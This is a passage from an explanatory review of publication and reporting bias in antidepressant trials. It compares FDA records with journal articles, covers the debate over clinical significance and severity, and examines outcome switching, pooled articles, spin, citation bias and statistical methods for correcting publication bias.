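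They then considered a hypothetical case in which only one company's record was biased. They used the journal data for one drug and the FDA data for the other 11, and repeated this for each drug in turn. Mirtazapine had an 81 percent chance of being the best when only its own record was biased. In five of the 12 analyses, the drug with the journal data rose to first place from second, fourth or eighth. Venlafaxine took first place although only one of its six trials was unpublished.

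Mirtazapine gained much more from biased reporting when its competitors' data were complete than when theirs were biased too. A company that reports all its trials honestly can therefore be at a disadvantage to one that does not, and improving reporting for only some drugs could make the rankings less accurate. Readers also cannot trust a drug's rank just because all its own trials are available.

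Trinquart and colleagues also separated the effects of missing trials and altered reporting. Missing trials alone changed 19 of the 66 comparisons between drugs by at least 100 percent, and altered reporting alone changed 21 by that much. So altered reporting distorted these comparisons about as much as missing trials did, though it inflated the average benefit somewhat less. Public registration of trials would help mainly with the missing ones. Trinquart and colleagues argued that an independent reviewer may need the protocol, the planned analysis and the raw data to catch altered results.

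Their network contained only comparisons with placebo. The researchers left out trials that test one antidepressant directly against another because they could not obtain the unpublished ones. Including head-to-head trials might have made the rankings more or less stable.

### How much benefit is left

In *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits*, published a month after the 2008 comparison, Kirsch, Deacon and colleagues (2008) used FDA data to argue that most patients should not be taking these drugs. They analysed 35 trials of fluoxetine, venlafaxine, nefazodone and paroxetine with 5,133 patients, of whom 3,292 took a drug and 1,841 took placebo. They had also requested files on sertraline and citalopram but left out both drugs because the files lacked average scores for some unsuccessful trials.

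Patients on a drug improved by an average of 9.6 points on the Hamilton scale, and patients on placebo by 7.8. The difference was 1.8 points, an effect size of 0.32. Patients on placebo therefore improved more than 80 percent as much as patients on a drug.

Kirsch and colleagues compared this difference with the standard that the National Institute for Clinical Excellence (NICE), which issues treatment guidelines in the United Kingdom, had used for depression. Under that standard, a benefit over placebo was clinically significant, meaning large enough to matter to patients, if it was at least three Hamilton points or an effect size of 0.50. The four drugs fell well short on average. They met the standard only in trials whose patients had an average starting score above about 28, at the upper end of what psychiatrists class as very severe depression. The team concluded that doctors had little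 reason to prescribe antidepressants to anyone less ill unless other treatments had failed.

Ioannidis (2008), in *Effectiveness of antidepressants*, pointed out that a meta-analysis of the journal articles alone would have put four of Turner's 12 drugs above NICE's standard, an effect size of 0.50. Those four were paroxetine, mirtazapine and both forms of venlafaxine. None of the 12 reaches 0.50 on FDA data.

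Turner and a co-author, Rosenthal, replied within weeks in *Efficacy of antidepressants* (2008), noting that the two teams' averages, 0.31 and 0.32, were almost identical. This is weaker evidence than independent confirmation, because Kirsch's four drugs were among Turner's 12 and both teams drew on the same FDA files. But it does show that the result holds under two methods, since Kirsch and colleagues worked from average scores and Turner and colleagues mostly from P values. The teams' figures for individual drugs were also fairly close.

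Turner and Rosenthal objected to the cut-off. Effect size is continuous, yet a drug with an effect size of 0.49 would fail and a nearly identical drug at 0.51 would pass. Jacob Cohen, the psychologist who proposed the conventional values for small and medium effects, had called those values arbitrary and said they had "no more reliable a basis than my own intuition". Turner and Rosenthal compared the drugs' efficacy to liquid in a glass, which was less full in the FDA data than in the journals but not empty. They advised doctors to be "circumspect but not dismissive" about antidepressants.

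They also questioned the alternative of trying psychotherapy first. Doctors would need to know how well it works, but no agency holds a complete file of psychotherapy trials against which to check the journals. The effect size of 0.31 for antidepressants looks unimpressive partly because the FDA's files made it possible to correct the published figure.

*Misinterpretation of randomized trial evidence*, a 2008 editorial in the British Journal of Hospital Medicine, also called NICE's three-point criterion arbitrary and stressed that Kirsch's own data showed a highly significant difference between drug and placebo. The argument about significance is a weaker reply than Turner and Rosenthal's, because nobody disputed that the difference was real. With thousands of patients, a meta-analysis can establish a benefit too small to matter.

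Ioannidis accepted that 0.50 was not an absolute threshold but was much more pessimistic about the drugs. He noted that most antidepressant trials last about six weeks, and argued that the important question for patients is whether a drug prevents suicide, job loss or other serious harm over the long term. He also suspected that the remaining biases in the FDA's data made the drugs look better than they were.

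I find the case against a fixed cut-off convincing, but rejecting the cut-off does not show that an effect size of 0.31 is worthwhile. Whether it is worthwhile depends on side effects, cost, the alternatives and how much a patient values a small chance of feeling better. Comparing the FDA files with the journals can only correct the effect size used in that judgment.

Later work has changed the estimated effect size very little. *Placebo effect in the treatment with antidepressants*, a German review from 2024, uses as its benchmark the effect size of 0.30 from a large meta-analysis by Cipriani and colleagues that included unpublished trials. The review puts the usual threshold for a clinically relevant benefit at more than four to six Hamilton points, stricter than the one NICE had used. In 2026, *Are antidepressants held to a different standard?* argued instead that modest benefits can matter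 a good deal in chronic or recurrent illnesses. The two sides now hardly disagree about the size of the benefit and differ mainly over how large it must be to matter.

### Severity and individual patients

Kirsch and colleagues had weaker evidence for their claim about severity than for their estimate of the average benefit. All but one of their patient groups had average starting scores in the very severe range, and none averaged in the range just below it. Their conclusion about moderate depression therefore depended heavily on one group from a fluoxetine trial.

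Ioannidis also raised the problem of the ecological fallacy, the mistake of inferring something about individuals from group averages. A group with an average score of 28 might include patients who scored 17, 27, 32 and 36. Trials with sicker patients on average could show a larger benefit even if, within each trial, the sicker patients gained less. Researchers need individual patients' scores to find out whether sicker patients benefit more.

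Stone and colleagues, whose team included FDA staff and Kirsch, had those scores. Their 2022 analysis covered 73,388 people in 232 placebo-controlled trials that companies had submitted to the FDA between 1979 and 2016. It included children, trials run after approval and drugs that the agency had not approved for depression. Patients improved by 9.8 points on a drug and 8.0 on placebo. The drugs' advantage was 1.75 points after adjusting for differences between trials.

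In adults, the advantage was 1.82 points, almost the same as in Kirsch's earlier study, but the effect size was 0.24 instead of 0.32. An effect size is the point difference divided by the spread of patients' scores, so the smaller figure reflects a wider spread rather than weaker drugs. At the spread implied by these figures, three points corresponds to an effect size of about 0.40, so a drug could meet the three-point version of NICE's standard and fail the 0.50 version.

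Sicker patients benefited more, but each additional point on the Hamilton scale at the start added only about 0.09 points to the drug's advantage. The estimated advantage was 1.1 points for a patient who started at 16 and 2.5 points for one who started at nearly 30, both below three points. Kirsch and colleagues had also found that the advantage rose steadily with severity, but in their trials it passed three points at an average starting score of about 28.

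Researchers still disagree about how well the drugs work in less severe depression. *A systematic review and network meta-analysis*, a 2024 comparison of treatments for new episodes, and a recent analysis of individual patients' data reached different conclusions. The 2024 paper suggests that different definitions may explain some of the disagreement. One study counted depression as less severe below 16 points on the Hamilton scale and the other below 19. The patient-level study could also look at a shorter set of core symptoms.

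An average advantage of 1.75 points could mean that nearly everyone gains a little or that a few people gain a lot. Stone and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities by examining the distribution of patients' improvements. The best-fitting model had three overlapping groups. Each group's average improvement was the same whether patients took a drug or placebo, and only the share of patients in each group differed.

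| Group | Average improvement (Hamilton points) | Share of patients on a drug | Share of patients on placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large response | 16.0 | 24.5% | 9.6% |
| Non-specific response | 8.9 | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| Minimal response | 1.7 | 12.2% | 21.5% |

Weighting the three averages by these shares gives 9.8 points for the drugs and 8.0 for placebo, which matches the overall results. On this model, about 15 percent of patients have a large response that they would not have had on placebo, so doctors would need to treat about seven people for one to benefit this way. That sounds much better than an average difference of 1.75 points, although both figures describe the same data.

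Meyerson, Pieper and Hoyle (2023), in *Use of Quantile Treatment Effects Analysis to Describe Antidepressant Response*, doubted that the three groups were real and thought the statistical model might have produced them. They obtained part of the data from Stone and colleagues to try another method. They kept the 57,313 patients who had started with a score of at least 20, ranked the drug and placebo patients separately from worst result to best, and compared patients at the same position in the two rankings.

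Patients on a drug did better than those on placebo at every rank examined. In the middle of the ranking, scores fell by 46.7 percent on a drug and 33.3 percent on placebo, a gap of 13.3 percentage points. Near both ends, the gap shrank to between 3 and 5 points. The comparison is therefore compatible with a small benefit for almost everyone, and the largest benefit for people who would have had a middling result on placebo.

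That reading assumes rank similarity, meaning that a patient in the middle of the drug group would, on average, have done about as well on placebo as a patient in the middle of the placebo group. Meyerson and colleagues tested this by checking whether initial severity affected the drug's advantage. It slightly affected the advantage measured in points but not as percentage improvement, so they used percentages. They had no other information about the patients to test and had not registered their analysis plan in advance.

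Neither method can show which patients benefit, because each patient took either a drug or placebo and nobody observed how the same patient would have done on the other. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that the truth may lie between the two accounts. They suggest a trial in which everyone takes placebo for about six weeks before being randomly assigned to a drug or more placebo. If they are right, the people who improved partially in that first phase should gain the most from the drug.

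## How negative trials were rewritten, pooled and overlooked

In the 2008 comparison, altered reporting accounted for roughly 40 percent of the published exaggeration. Because that average doesn't show what was changed in each article, researchers have also compared individual articles with the FDA reviews of the same trials. Some articles omitted the failed outcome, and others merged failed trials and presented the result as a success. These comparisons establish that two accounts of a trial differ, but not that anyone meant to mislead.

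### A new main outcome

Eleven articles in the 2008 comparison led with a favourable result as if it had been the planned primary outcome, although the drug had failed on the actual primary outcome. Turner and colleagues found that only two of the eleven reported the failed outcome, and both placed it below the favourable result.

Authors could also get a new main result by changing the analysis instead of the depression scale. For example, leaving out dropouts would have made the unsuccessful paroxetine trial for panic disorder look like a success.

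Researchers who later pooled the published results could not correct for the omissions in the other nine articles because they could copy only the numbers printed there.

Picking the best result afterwards exaggerates a drug's benefit even when every printed number is accurate. Suppose that a trial has $k$ outcomes and that the drug's true effect size on each of them is $g$. Luck raises some of the measured effects and lowers others. If the authors always lead with the largest, its average size will be

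$$g + m_k\, s\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

Here $s$ is the standard error of each measured effect, $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors, and $m_k$ is the average of the largest of $k$ draws from a standard normal distribution (0.56 for two draws, 1.16 for five). With 75 patients in each group, $s$ is about 0.16. If the correlation is 0.7, presenting the better of two outcomes as the main result adds 0.05 to the effect size on average, and presenting the best of five adds 0.10.

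Turner and colleagues call this danger HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known". Holding authors to a protocol written in advance prevents it.

### Patients who quit

An article is harder to judge when its analysis is better than the planned one. That can happen with dropouts, because statisticians disagree about how to handle them.

The traditional method, and the usual one in the FDA's reviews, is last observation carried forward (LOCF). If someone starts at 24 points, improves to 20 by week 2 and then quits, the analysts enter 20 for week 8. The main alternative is a mixed model for repeated measures (MMRM), which uses the scores from every visit to estimate what the group averages would have been at the end if everyone had stayed. A typical version is

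$$y_{it} = \alpha_t + \delta_t d_i + \gamma_t b_i + c_i + \varepsilon_{it}$$

where $y_{it}$ is the improvement of patient $i$ at visit $t$, $d_i$ is 1 for patients on the drug and 0 for those on placebo, $b_i$ is the patient's starting score, and $c_i$ allows for differences between the investigators who ran the trial. The analysts want to know $\delta_t$ at the last visit, which is the drug's advantage at the end of the trial. The errors $\varepsilon_{it}$ for one patient are correlated from visit to visit, so the early scores of patients who quit help to estimate how they would have done later.

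An invented trial shows how the two methods can give different results. A hundred patients take a drug and a hundred take placebo. After week 4, 20 patients in each group quit, having improved by 3 points. The remaining 80 in each group have improved by 5 points at week 4. By week 8, they have improved by 10 points on the drug and 7 on placebo.

LOCF assigns 3 points to the patients who quit, so the averages are 8.6 on the drug and 6.2 on placebo, a difference of 2.4. MMRM takes into account that these patients were 2 points behind the others at week 4. If such gaps usually persist, the model in effect places them 2 points behind at week 8 as well, at 8 on the drug and 5 on placebo. The averages become 9.6 and 6.6, and the drug's advantage grows to 3.0 points without any change in the data.

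Goldstein, Mallinckrodt and colleagues at Eli Lilly argued for a mixed-effects model for repeated measures (MMRM) in *Duloxetine in the Treatment of Major Depressive Disorder* (2002), an article on an eight-week trial. They randomly assigned 173 patients to duloxetine, placebo or fluoxetine, and more than a third left early. They objected that using last observation carried forward (LOCF) means assuming that patients don't quit because of side effects or lack of benefit, and that those who quit would not have changed afterwards. In this trial, significantly more patients on placebo than on duloxetine quit because they felt the treatment wasn't working.

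The choice of method made little difference to significance on the Hamilton scale, the trial's primary outcome. Duloxetine's advantage over placebo was 3.1 points by MMRM (P = 0.009) and 2.4 points by LOCF (P = 0.012). The LOCF analysis excluded eight patients who quit in the first week, six of them from the duloxetine group.

Whether duloxetine showed a significant benefit for remission, meaning that a patient's symptoms had almost gone, depended on the statistical method. By mixed-model repeated measures (MMRM), an estimated 56 percent of patients on duloxetine and 32 percent on placebo reached remission, a significant difference (P = 0.022). By last observation carried forward (LOCF), the figures were 43 and 27 percent, and the difference was not significant (P = 0.072). Goldstein and colleagues reported both results in the body of the article but only the MMRM result in the abstract.

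Their criticism of LOCF is sound, but MMRM assumes that patients who quit would have carried on like similar patients who stayed. For patients who quit because of side effects, it therefore estimates the benefit of continuing a drug they could not tolerate. Reasonable statisticians could choose either method, so it matters whether they choose before seeing the results. Goldstein and colleagues did not state which method the protocol had specified.

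### Two failed trials in one positive article

In 2008 the FDA approved desvenlafaxine (Pristiq), a close relative of venlafaxine. Its maker had tested it against placebo and venlafaxine in two trials, trial 309 in Europe with 364 patients and trial 317 in the United States with 350. The FDA judged both negative. They appeared in only one journal article, which pooled them and reported a positive result.

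Pooling can legitimately produce a statistically significant result from two trials that were each too small to reach significance alone. Suppose two trials each have 115 patients on a drug and 115 on placebo, and each finds an effect size of 0.20. The P value of each trial is about 0.13. Pooling them leaves the effect size at 0.20 but doubles the number of patients, which lowers the P value to about 0.03.

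In their 2022 update, Turner and colleagues tested whether pooling could explain the significant result in the desvenlafaxine article. They pooled the two trials' primary results as the FDA had reported them and got an effect size of 0.10 (confidence interval −0.08 to 0.28, P = 0.27). With that much uncertainty, the effect size would have had to be about 0.18 to reach significance, so pooling alone could not explain the article's result. The article also used a mixed model for repeated measures (MMRM), whereas the primary analysis in the FDA's files used last observation carried forward (LOCF).

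The article's abstract gave the significant pooled result but not the nonsignificant results of the separate trials. The results section also opened with the pooled result, and the separate results began only on its fifth page. A reader who got that far could learn that each trial had failed, which was impossible in the nine articles that omitted the primary outcome. Turner and colleagues still classed both trials as not transparently published. They would have accepted separate articles, or a combined one that gave prominence to the two failures.

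If MMRM handled these dropouts better, 0.10 may be too low an estimate of the drug's effect. But the trials were to be judged by the LOCF result, and readers of the abstract did not learn that both had failed by that standard. The researchers may have switched methods because they thought MMRM was better or because it gave a more favorable result, and the published record is consistent with either explanation.

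### The 107 pooled articles

The desvenlafaxine article was one of many. De Vries and colleagues searched for trials that had no article of their own and found 107 pooled articles that included at least one. Of the 51 trials that the FDA had not judged positive, 21 appeared only in pooled articles, compared with two of the 54 positive trials.

Only 13 of the 107 articles were mainly about the question the trials had been designed to answer, whether the drug worked better than placebo. Another 28 were about safety, 27 were about secondary measures of efficacy, such as anxiety or a comparison with another drug, and 26 were about which patients responded best. The remaining 13 covered other aspects of efficacy.

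Of the 13 articles on the original question, four gave separate results for individual trials. They covered five of the 23 trials that had appeared only in pooled form. De Vries and colleagues found separate results for three more trials in articles on other subjects, where they thought a doctor was unlikely to look.

The same trials appeared in many pooled articles. Of the two Cymbalta (duloxetine) trials that Lilly had defended as published, HMAT-A was in 44 pooled articles and HMAQ-B was in 36. Eight articles compared venlafaxine with SSRIs, and three examined how age and sex affected the response to venlafaxine. Critics call it "salami slicing" when researchers split one body of data into many thin publications.

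De Vries and colleagues also classified each article's conclusion from its abstract, counting 88 as positive, 14 as neutral and five as negative. All five negative conclusions concerned harms. One article was about duloxetine's general safety, two were about suicidality with paroxetine, and two were about desvenlafaxine's effect on blood pressure and the symptoms of stopping the drug.

The definition of a positive conclusion was broad enough to include articles that only called the drug well tolerated or as effective as a competitor. Many articles could also be expected to reach positive conclusions about efficacy, since the drugs do beat placebo on average and a pooled article can combine successful trials with failures. But no article reached a negative conclusion about efficacy, even though the FDA had declined to call 21 of those 23 trials positive.

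Pooling trials makes sense for studying rare harms. If a drug causes a serious reaction in one patient in 500, a trial with 75 patients on the drug has only a 14 percent chance of including at least one case. Across twenty such trials, the chance rises to 95 percent. De Vries and colleagues noted that researchers had convincingly established the link between antidepressants and suicidality only by pooling trials.

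Pooling can also make a drug look safer than it is. Regulators approved the slow-release form of bupropion only at 300 to 400 mg a day, but a pooled safety article included patients on as little as 50 mg. Side effects often increase with the dose, so including them probably made the approved doses look safer. De Vries and colleagues suggested that journals publish pooled analyses only if the articles report each trial's result or cite an article that does.

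The title *Hiding negative trials by pooling them* implies intent, but the researchers conceded in the text that they could not be certain of it. Company employees had often co-written the pooled articles, which the researchers thought raised the question of whether commercial interests had played a part. Pooled articles are an inexpensive way to keep a drug in the public eye, but a company scientist with a large set of trial data also has ordinary scientific reasons to analyse it more than once.

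### Four plain failures

Even a trial published in its own article, with its primary outcome intact, can mislead readers. In 1986, Rickels, Amsterdam and Avallone published a trial of fluoxetine with a P value of 0.10 for its primary outcome. They reported that result but concluded that the drug's effect was "significantly more marked than the effect produced by placebo". This is spin in the narrow sense, and a meta-analyst can still use the correct result.

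In their other 2018 paper, on cumulative bias, de Vries and colleagues worked out how often negative trials reached readers without any such distortion. They followed 105 antidepressant trials through one stage after another. (They classed one fewer trial as positive than the paper on pooling did.)

| Trials remaining at each stage | Positive according to the FDA | Negative or questionable according to the FDA |
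|---|---|---|
| All trials | 53 | 52 |
| Published | 52 | 25 |
| Published without becoming positive through omitted or switched outcomes | 52 | 15 |
| No claim in the abstract that the drug was effective | – | 10 |
| No milder spin either | – | 4 |

Half of the trials in the FDA's files had not succeeded, but only four of the 77 published trials, or 5 percent, were reported with a clear statement that the drug had not beaten placebo. More than half of the negative and questionable trials were not published. Of the rest, ten were reported as positive, five had a spun abstract, and six had their failure obscured in milder ways.

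The last step is the most debatable. In five of those six cases, the abstract contained mild spin, such as a suggestion that the drug had done numerically better than placebo. The sixth article had no abstract, but its discussion section included the phrase "trend for efficacy". Such statements may well be true, since Turner found that the drug did numerically better in almost every trial, and they may be useful to readers. If these six articles count as honest reports of failure, the total rises from four to ten, or 13 percent of published trials, still far below half.

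Even negative trials that were reported as negative were harder to come across, because other papers cited them less. By January 2016, positive trials had an average of 92 citations in Web of Science, a database that records which papers cite one another, while negative trials had 32. The four negative trials with clearly negative abstracts averaged 25, so together they had about as many citations as one average positive trial. Negative trials with spin or mild spin averaged 36, but with so few trials the difference between 25 and 36 could easily be due to chance (P = 0.50).

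Other researchers can create citation bias by choosing what to cite, even if the people who ran the trial play no part. Journals may also contribute, because the positive trials appeared in more prominent ones, with a median impact factor (a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's articles) of 3.5, against 2.4 for the negative trials. A reader who finds studies through the reference lists of other papers will therefore see more positive trials than one who searches a database.

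### Doubts about successful trials

Articles on successful trials can also mislead. *Spin in RCTs of anxiety medication with a positive primary outcome* (Beijers, Jeronimus and colleagues, 2017) examined 41 successful randomised clinical trials (RCTs) of antidepressants for anxiety disorders, which companies had published in 38 articles. Roest and colleagues had assembled most of these trials for an earlier study.

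Beijers and colleagues listed the concerns that FDA staff had raised in their reviews about how well the drug worked in each trial. They generally counted a concern only if at least two FDA parties, such as the medical reviewer and the statistician, had expressed it. They then looked for each concern in the abstract or discussion of the matching article and found only six of the 35 (17 percent).

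The FDA's most common concern was that the trial offered no evidence that higher doses worked better. Staff raised it in 11 cases, and the articles mentioned it in four of them. Only two of the FDA's other concerns appeared in the articles. Some of these other concerns could have mattered more to a doctor, for example that the drug had not worked in one sex or was less effective than drugs already on the market.

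The published articles listed 78 limitations that the FDA had not raised, about two per article, but most of these would apply to almost any drug trial. Sixty-eight percent of the articles mentioned the lack of long-term research, and many also included a warning that the results might not hold for the kinds of patients excluded from the trial. A reader could easily mistake such a list for a candid account of the trial's weaknesses.

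Beijers and colleagues counted every missing concern about efficacy as spin, which is too broad a use of the word. They did not check whether the figures behind a concern were in the results section, where an attentive reader might have found them. They also had to judge what counted as a concern. Two researchers working separately initially agreed on only 62 percent of the concerns in the articles and settled the rest by discussion.

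Some of the omissions may have been innocent, because a minority of the articles came out before the FDA approved the drug, and their authors may not have known what its reviewers thought. Beijers and colleagues replied that they were testing whether authors had thought about the limits of their own trials, not whether they had passed on the FDA's criticisms. That standard is fair for the most common concern, because authors who had tested several doses could see whether the higher ones had worked better.

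### Motives without a company

Drug companies' financial motive for making their products look good does not seem to explain everything above. In the paper on cumulative bias, de Vries and colleagues found signs of similar bias in research on psychotherapy for depression, where no manufacturer has a patent to protect. Of 55 psychotherapy trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health, 13 were unpublished, and on average these had found a markedly smaller benefit than the published ones.

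De Vries and colleagues also read the abstracts of 142 psychotherapy papers from an earlier meta-analysis, which had classed 49 of them as negative. Only 12 of the 142 abstracts (8 percent) presented the therapy as no more effective than the control condition. Another 19 percent were mixed, and the remaining 73 percent were positive.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence on drugs. De Vries and colleagues had no regulator's files, so they could not establish which outcome had been primary in each trial, and they did not claim that any particular abstract was biased. Still, the pattern suggests that overly favorable accounts of failed trials can appear even when no drug company is involved.

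Academic researchers have careers to advance and may believe in the treatments they study. They may also gain readers by presenting negative results favorably. Among the negative psychotherapy trials, those with a plainly negative abstract averaged 26 citations, compared with 59 for those with a positive abstract and 87 for those with a mixed one. The difference was borderline significant (P = 0.05), and de Vries and colleagues considered the sample too small to determine whether spin attracts citations.

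## Whether statistics can find the bias without the regulator's files

In most fields, as in psychotherapy research, nobody has a full list of trials and their planned outcomes. Statisticians have developed methods for detecting signs of missing or altered results from the published numbers alone. They can rarely check whether a method gives the right answer, because they don't know the unpublished results. They can check it on the antidepressant trials, where a method that works should bring the journals' average effect size of 0.41 down to near the FDA's 0.31.

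### Lopsided funnels

A funnel plot shows each trial as a point, with effect size on the horizontal axis and standard error on the vertical axis, so that the largest trials are at the top. Chance affects small trials more, so the points spread out toward the bottom. If no trials are missing, the points usually form a symmetrical upside-down funnel. Selective publication leaves a gap at the lower left, where the small trials with weak results would be.

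Egger's test measures how lopsided the funnel is. It fits a line through the points, giving more weight to the more precise trials:

$$g_i = a + b\,s_i$$

Here $g_i$ is the effect size of trial $i$ and $s_i$ is its standard error. If $b$ is clearly above zero, small trials tend to report larger effects than big ones. Selective publication can cause this, but so can real differences between trials, for example if the small trials enrolled sicker patients who had more to gain. A contour-enhanced funnel plot helps to distinguish these explanations by marking where a trial would be significant at the 1, 5 and 10 percent levels. If trials seem to be missing mostly from the non-significant area, selective publication is the more likely cause.

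Researchers can also use the funnel to correct the average. In trim and fill, they remove the unmatched points on the right, find the centre of the rest, put the removed points back and add an invented mirror image of each on the left. In regression adjustment, they use $a$, the effect that the line predicts for an imaginary trial so large that its standard error is zero, because a trial of that size should have no trouble getting published.

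*Assessment of regression-based methods to adjust for publication bias* (Moreno, Sutton and colleagues, 2009) compared these corrections on simulated data. In one example, where the true effect was 0.40 (on a different scale from Hedges' g), ordinary pooling gave 0.58 and regression gave 0.38. Several versions of regression consistently beat trim and fill. All the methods tended to do worse with fewer trials or when the trials' true effects varied for unexplained reasons. Correcting only after a test had detected bias generally worked less well than correcting every time.

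An overlapping team, Moreno, Sutton and colleagues (2009), then tried the methods on real data in *Novel methods to deal with publication biases*, using the journal results that Turner and colleagues had collected. The contour-enhanced plot was severely lopsided, and the pattern appeared to follow the lines of statistical significance. Regression adjustment gave an effect size of 0.29 (confidence interval 0.23 to 0.35), according to Shakil and Schimmack in *Using the R-index to detect questionable research practices in SSRI studies*. Trim and fill did not come as close to the FDA's 0.31. Moreno and colleagues caution that this was a single set of company-sponsored trials, and that the methods might not suit research on side effects, where a company may prefer to hide the significant results. The page with these cautions is reproduced in slides by Palmer, Peters and colleagues (2009), *Contour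 enhanced funnel plots for meta-analysis*.

A useful test should also find no bias when the missing trials are added back. *Testing for publication bias in meta-analysis under Copas selection model* (2020) checked this with Egger's test and a new test designed to respond only to selective publication. Both detected bias in the published trials, with P values below 0.01. On all the FDA-registered trials, the new test gave a P value of 0.24 and Egger's test gave 0.07. The Egger's result is borderline, so some of the asymmetry it measures may have had a cause other than selective publication.

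### Corrections that disagree

Selection models make an explicit assumption about how a trial's result affects its chance of publication. Some of them then give extra weight to published trials of the kind that usually go missing:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{\sum w_i\, g_i/\pi_i}{\sum w_i/\pi_i}$$

The sums cover only the published trials. Here $w_i$ is trial $i$'s usual weight in a meta-analysis, and $\pi_i$ is the estimated probability that a trial with the same result would be published. A trial with a 25 percent chance of publication counts four times, once for itself and three times for similar trials that presumably went unpublished.

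The publication probabilities $\pi_i$ are hard to estimate without the unpublished results. Huang, Morikawa and colleagues (2021), in *Adjusting for publication bias in meta-analysis via inverse probability weighting*, used the number of missing trials and their sizes, which a public registry can often supply. They chose the probabilities so that the reweighted published trials matched the full set in number and, roughly, in size. In one version, their estimates imply that a trial with a P value of about 0.32 in the drug's favour had a 49 percent chance of publication, and one just under 0.05 had a 95 percent chance. When they fitted the same curve to all the trials, including the unpublished results, the chances were about 25 and 80 percent. The method correctly showed that publication depended on significance, but it overestimated the chance of publication in both cases.

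Other researchers have tried other methods on the same journal data. Shakil and Schimmack looked for a subset of trials with high statistical power and less sign of bias, and ended up with the 14 largest. *A Robust Bayesian Copas Selection Model for Quantifying and Correcting Publication Bias* (2020) used a more flexible version of the Copas selection model, in which a trial's chance of publication depends on its effect size and precision.

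| Method applied to the journal data | Corrected effect size (FDA value: 0.31) |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.41 |
| Regression adjustment (Moreno and colleagues) | 0.29 |
| Largest trials only (Shakil and Schimmack) | 0.34 |
| Robust Bayesian Copas model | 0.24 |
| Older selection models, as run by Huang and colleagues | 0.36 to 0.37 |
| Weighting with the sizes of missing trials (Huang and colleagues) | 0.33 to 0.34 |

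All the corrections move the average in the right direction, but the corrected averages range from 0.24 to 0.37. Without the FDA's files, a researcher would have had little basis for choosing among them. Their confidence intervals are not always a reliable guide either. One of the older selection models gave 0.37 with a confidence interval of 0.36 to 0.41, which excludes the FDA's value.

Huang and colleagues judged their results against a benchmark of 0.34 instead of 0.31. Combining the journals' figures for the published trials with the FDA's figures for the missing ones gives almost exactly 0.34, so the benchmark probably still includes the altered results. Weighting can make up for missing trials, but it uses the published effect sizes unchanged. It also requires a list of the missing trials, which in this test came from the FDA.

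A more recent test used a different set of antidepressant trials, from the meta-analysis by Cipriani and colleagues. In *External anchors reveal target-population effects hidden by published clinical-trial evidence*, Dan, Nakano and Hoshino (2026) set aside 12 unpublished comparisons of a drug with placebo and tried to recover the overall average from the other 71. The published comparisons averaged 0.31, and the benchmark, the average of all 83, was 0.25. PET, a common regression adjustment, gave 0.03, which would mean the drugs had almost no effect. Another method, p-curve, which uses the significant P values, gave 0.35, further from the benchmark than the unadjusted average.

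Regression can fail this badly because it extrapolates from real trials to an infinitely large one, and antidepressant trials are mostly small. Suppose published trials with 75 patients per group have an average effect size of 0.42, and those with 150 per group have an average of 0.36. A straight line fitted against the standard error predicts an effect size of 0.22 for an infinitely large trial. A line fitted against the square of the standard error, which is also common practice, predicts 0.30. Both lines fit the two averages exactly, so the data can't show which is right.

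Dan and colleagues proposed using outside information about how patients fare without treatment. Trials whose placebo patients were more severely ill tended to report larger effects, so if the placebo groups in published trials differ from the patients one would expect, the difference can give some indication of which trials are missing. Their method gave 0.22 (confidence interval 0.15 to 0.30), which is closer to 0.25 than the uncorrected 0.31. However, a plain random-effects average of all 83 comparisons is 0.285, and the uncorrected figure is closer to that. The test was also easier than a real application would be, because the information about untreated patients came from the trials' own placebo groups, not an independent survey.

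### One drug at a time

Funnel plots did not show which drugs' results were inflated. Trinquart and colleagues plotted the journal data separately for each of the 12 drugs in their ranking study and saw no asymmetry in any of the plots, although they knew that trials were missing.

The drugs had about four published trials each on average. Bupropion had one, which is too few to show any asymmetry. With four or five trials, chance can easily hide a gap in the funnel plot or create one. The standard error of the slope in Egger's test shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of trials, so it is about three times as large with five trials as with 51 of a similar mix of sizes. A slope three standard errors above zero in the full set would typically be about one standard error above zero for a single drug. Trinquart and colleagues considered formal tests of asymmetry inappropriate with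 so few trials.

Combining the drugs provides enough trials, but it requires an assumption about how the bias in one drug's record relates to the bias in another's. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* tried to correct the rankings this way. It assumed that bias worked similarly across the 12 drugs, so that each drug's estimate could draw on the trials of the others. One model used regression against the standard error. The other was a selection model in which less precise trials were less likely to be published. The table gives the results for five drugs and the average for all 12. (Some figures differ slightly from the earlier ones because the network model estimates all the drugs together.)

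| Drug | FDA | Journals, uncorrected | Journals, regression | Journals, selection model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluoxetine | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Sertraline | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Mirtazapine | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Paroxetine | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Venlafaxine | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Average of all 12 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.34 |

The selection model's estimates differed from the FDA's by 0.04 on average, compared with 0.11 for the uncorrected journal data, and were closer than the uncorrected data for every drug except fluoxetine. Regression increased the average difference to 0.15, and its estimates were closer than the uncorrected data for only four of the 12 drugs. The paper's conclusion that the adjusted estimates were closer to the FDA's is therefore true of the selection model but not of regression.

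Assuming that bias is similar for every drug can cause large errors, as it did for fluoxetine. Its published effect was barely inflated, but regression reduced it to almost nothing because of a pattern found mainly in other drugs' trials. The selection model also corrected too evenly, lowering every drug's effect by 13 to 26 percent although the real exaggeration varied much more. Mirtazapine therefore kept much of its undeserved advantage. Its chance of being the best drug fell only from 30 percent in the uncorrected data to 22 percent, compared with 7 percent in the FDA data.

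The selection model's success also depended partly on the researchers' guesses about how likely trials were to be published, which they had to specify in advance. Their central guesses were about 80 percent for the most precise trials and 40 percent for the least precise. These were reasonable, but someone studying a less familiar field might have guessed worse. A later selection model, in *Publication bias adjustment in network meta-analysis* (2024), allowed the chance of publication to differ between types of comparison. In a set of 69 published and 28 unpublished trials, it produced estimates for paroxetine and fluvoxamine close to those from nearly all the trials together. Like Huang and colleagues' method, it relied on records of the unpublished trials.

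### Too many successes

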